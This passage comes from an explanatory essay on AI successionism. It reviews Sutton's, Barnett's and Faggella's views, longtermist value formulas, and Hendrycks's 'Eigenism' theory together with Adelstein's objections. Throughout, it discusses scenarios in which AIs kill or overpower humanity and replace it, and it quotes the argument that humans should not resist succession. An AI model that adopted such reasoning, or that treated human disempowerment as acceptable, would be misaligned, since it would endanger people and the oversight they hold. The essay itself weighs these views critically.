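Hendrycks counts Richard Sutton among them. Sutton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on reinforcement learning. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Asked about extinction, he said that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK." In a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AIs to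 children and asked whether parents would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. He added that he doesn't think there is "anything sacred about human DNA".

Few parents would want the button. But they also have good reason to expect that their children will not kill them, because children inherit most of human nature and grow up loving the people who raise them. The dispute is about whether AIs would turn out that way. Sutton's condition about "the best universe" also leaves open what would make one universe better than another.

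Utilitarians and accelerationists disagree about whether the machines that replace humans need to be conscious. An accelerationist might be completely satisfied with Bostrom's "Disneyland with no children", where nobody is conscious, but a utilitarian would consider it worthless. Hendrycks nevertheless thinks utilitarians are the greater danger, because there seem to be more of them among AI leaders and because a theory about wellbeing sounds kind. That may well make it more persuasive, but people who care about wellbeing would at least want to know whether the machines had any before letting them replace humans.

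Other successionists fit neither group neatly. In June 2025 the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella held a symposium called "Worthy Successor". According to a report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the aim should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. Scott Alexander, who described the fish farms, is more cautious. *Should The Future Be Human?* sets out what would make him more willing to accept AIs as successors, including consciousness, distinct individuals, and an interest in things like art and philosophy. Most of this concerns what the successors would be like, but how they came to power matters as well, since killing humans to take their place would be wrong however worthy the successors were.

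### Longtermism and the case for delay

Critics of effective altruism often make the same charge against longtermism, the view that decisions today should give very heavy weight to effects on the far future because so many people could live then. In a 2019 paper, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote that people evaluating an action can often ignore, at least initially, its effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years.

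Émile Torres, a philosopher and longtime critic, argues that longtermists want to preserve intelligent life that began on Earth, and that this might involve replacing humanity with a "posthuman" species. Jargon from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed, supports this argument. According to AI Frontiers, the institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life from Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. If humans died out and happy AIs inherited the universe, that would count as a disaster for humans but hardly for intelligent life from Earth.

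The distinction affects how to read some longtermist calculations. Forethought estimates the value of the future by multiplying the chance of avoiding a worthless future, which it calls surviving, by how good the future would then be, as a share of the best possible. If the chance of surviving is 99% and the future would be only 1% as good as possible, the product is 0.0099. A plan that cut the chance to 89% but made the future 2% as good as possible would score 0.0178, about 80% higher. Forethought counts any future with substantial value as surviving, including one that belongs to AIs, so readers can't tell from the formula alone what happens to humans. Someone who took "surviving" to mean human survival would find this plan shocking.

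Still, most longtermists who work on AI want to prevent human extinction, and many want to slow AI down. Matthew Barnett thinks this is inconsistent. He co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so he has an interest in faster AI progress, but his argument deserves an answer.

The usual case for delay is that a catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of the future, while a delay would only postpone it, so even a small reduction in risk is worth a long wait. Barnett agrees that this works for an asteroid, which would leave nobody to build a civilisation. But if AIs killed or overpowered humanity, they would survive and might go on to fill the galaxy with complex and happy lives. The killing would be terrible for the people alive at the time, but from a strictly utilitarian point of view, the distant future would not be lost. He concludes that the usual argument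 relies on a further preference for the human species. During a delay, people will also die of diseases that AI might have cured.

He accepts that a utilitarian could still justify delay by showing that AIs would have no experiences, or much worse ones than humans, but he complains that people rarely argue for this. But uncertainty about what AIs would experience is a better reason for delay than he allows. If nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would be wonderful or empty, a utilitarian has a strong reason to find out before doing anything irreversible.

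Barnett and Hendrycks largely agree about what utilitarianism implies but draw opposite conclusions from it. If Barnett is right that effective altruists give humanity more weight than utilitarianism justifies, Hendrycks has less reason to fear them.

### Whether a utilitarian would really replace humans

Effective altruists discussed Hendrycks's essay in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a thread on their forum. The original poster rejected his conclusions but called the essay well informed. One commenter answered that the movement is "almost obsessively" concerned about extinction.

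Another commenter wrote that anyone who wants a flourishing AI still has to solve the alignment problem, since a universe of paperclips would contain no happy AIs either. This gives utilitarians a strong reason to oppose reckless development. But this reason protects humans only until somebody learns to build an AI that reliably produces wellbeing, which is the situation Hendrycks worries about. A third commenter added that a misaligned AI might happen to want its own wellbeing and be very good at achieving it.

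AIs may also have no experiences at all, in which case giving them all the resources would produce no happiness. But even if there is only a 10% chance that the AIs in the table can feel anything, giving them all the resources has an expected value of 1,000,000, which is still 100 times what humans would get from the same resources. A utilitarian who simply multiplied would keep the resources for humans only if the chance were below one in 1,000.

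The doubt matters more if waiting is possible. If it took 1,000 years to find out whether AIs are conscious, and their civilisation would last a billion years, waiting would lose about a millionth of the total value, while handing over the world at once would carry a 90% chance of losing all of it. A patient utilitarian would therefore keep humans in charge until the question was settled, unless rivals made waiting impossible.

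Doubt about which moral theory is right works in a similar way. A person who is fairly sure of utilitarianism but gives some credence to human rights could set aside resources for humans as a precaution. Shulman and Bostrom find this plausible, but they note that weighting each theory by the size of what is at stake has the opposite result. The theory with the largest numbers then usually wins, even when hardly anyone believes it.

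Hendrycks treats impartiality as a mistake because it leads to a conclusion that most people hate. The most pointed reply in the thread was that slave owners also hated where impartiality led. Shulman and Bostrom similarly warn that people have often used special privileges for their own group to justify oppression.

This is a good reason not to dismiss the interests of a conscious AI, but a poor reason to accept replacement. Abolitionists asked slave owners to stop owning people, not to die so that happier people could use their land. The demand that humans be replaced comes from maximizing total wellbeing without limits on what may be done to increase it. Someone can be impartial and still hold that every conscious being, human or digital, has a right not to be killed for the sake of a larger total.

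### Hendrycks's alternative

Hendrycks would give up impartiality instead. In June 2026 he proposed a theory of his own, and *Suicidal Compassion* recommends it. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, starts from the idea that identity is a matter of degree. Part of what makes a woman who she is, such as her memories and values, also exists in her husband and children. She should care about each being in proportion to how much of her pattern it carries:

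S = c1 × w1 + c2 × w2 + ... + cn × wn

Here w is a being's wellbeing and c, which ranges from 0 to 1, is its connectedness to her. The formula describes an egoist if c is 1 for her and 0 for everyone else, and a utilitarian if c is the same for everyone.

To measure c, Hendrycks treats identity as a collection of pieces of information and divides the credit for each piece among everyone who carries it. Suppose 60% of the woman's pattern exists only in her, she shares 10% with her husband alone, and she shares 30% with all eight billion people. Her own c is 0.6 plus half of 0.1, or 0.65. Her husband's is 0.05, and a stranger's is about 0.00000000004. Hendrycks made rough estimates for a typical person:

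| Being | Connectedness |
|---|---|
| Self | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 0.093 |
| Only child | 0.085 |
| Close AI companion, if conscious | 0.070 |
| Best friend | 0.020 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 |
| One foreign stranger | 0.00000000000063 |
| All 7.8 billion foreign strangers together | 0.0049 |

Hendrycks rules out replacement by arguing that a government should use the same formula, but with its community's pattern of shared history, laws and relationships in place of one person's. For example, a happy population might have wellbeing of 80 each, with 10% of its pattern being generic, such as common knowledge that any newcomer would share. If trillions of AIs arrive whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each, they can take over only the generic 10%, however many there are, so the community's score falls from 80 to 72.1. Under total utilitarianism, enough such AIs would always outweigh the humans.

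The result depends on the AIs being less happy than the humans, but super-beneficiaries would be happier. If each AI had a wellbeing of 80,000, the AIs alone would score 10% of that, or 8,000, compared with 80 for the original community. Keeping the humans as well would raise the score only to 8,072. So under Eigenism, replacing the community with a huge number of mildly happy machines would lower the score, but replacing it with a utility monster would raise the score unless the monster shared almost nothing with the community. If the monster had a thousand times the humans' wellbeing, it would need to share only a little more than 0.1%. AIs that had learned from human writing would probably share more than that, and Hendrycks wants AIs to become closely involved in human communities, which would raise the figure.

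### Odd results of Eigenism

Adelstein, one of the people Hendrycks criticised, attacks the theory in detail in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* (2026), objecting that it gives weight to similarity, which has no moral importance. Under the theory, a man would have more reason to save a stranger's child than his own if the stranger's child happened to resemble him more. This would seldom happen in practice, because Hendrycks's estimates rely heavily on shared life and attention. But a parent's reason for running into a burning house is to save the child, not to preserve the part of the parent that the child carries.

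Dividing credit among copies has worse implications. Hendrycks introduced this rule to explain why deleting 999 of 1,000 identical AIs is more like closing browser tabs than killing 999 people. But it implies that if someone is already being tortured, making a million exact copies who suffer the same torture adds nothing bad, because they all share one person's credit. The formula also behaves like an average, so adding billions of slightly less wretched people to a world where everyone is wretched counts as an improvement.

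Adelstein complains that on this theory a person matters 360 billion times as much to themselves as a foreign stranger does, and the estimates in the table put the ratio even higher, at about 900 billion. At that ratio, all 1.4 billion people in India together would count for about 1/650 as much as oneself, so one's own dinner would matter more than dinner for the whole country. A commenter in the *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* thread noticed that the family dog has about three quarters of the weight of all foreign strangers combined.

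Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative. He also argues that people have much stronger reasons not to harm strangers than to help them, because everyone benefits from living where others condemn cruelty. That is true, but it protects strangers only as long as cruel people face consequences, so it gives very little protection to someone whom nobody would defend.

He hopes the theory will make AI safer. He argues that a model that serves hundreds of millions of people in the same way has no real tie to any of them, so it would lose nothing of itself by destroying them. An AI with years of private memories of one person, by contrast, would have a selfish reason to protect that person. His table rates such an AI as more than three times as connected to its user as a best friend is, so the theory will not reassure people who fear that AI companions will replace friends.

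It is also unclear how this would protect everybody else. An AI devoted to its owner might help him against his neighbours, and billions of people may never have a devoted AI. Hendrycks expects AIs with different human partners to unite against any attack on humanity, since each would have someone to lose. They might do so if everyone were attacked at once, but they would have much less reason to if the attack were only on people without AI partners.
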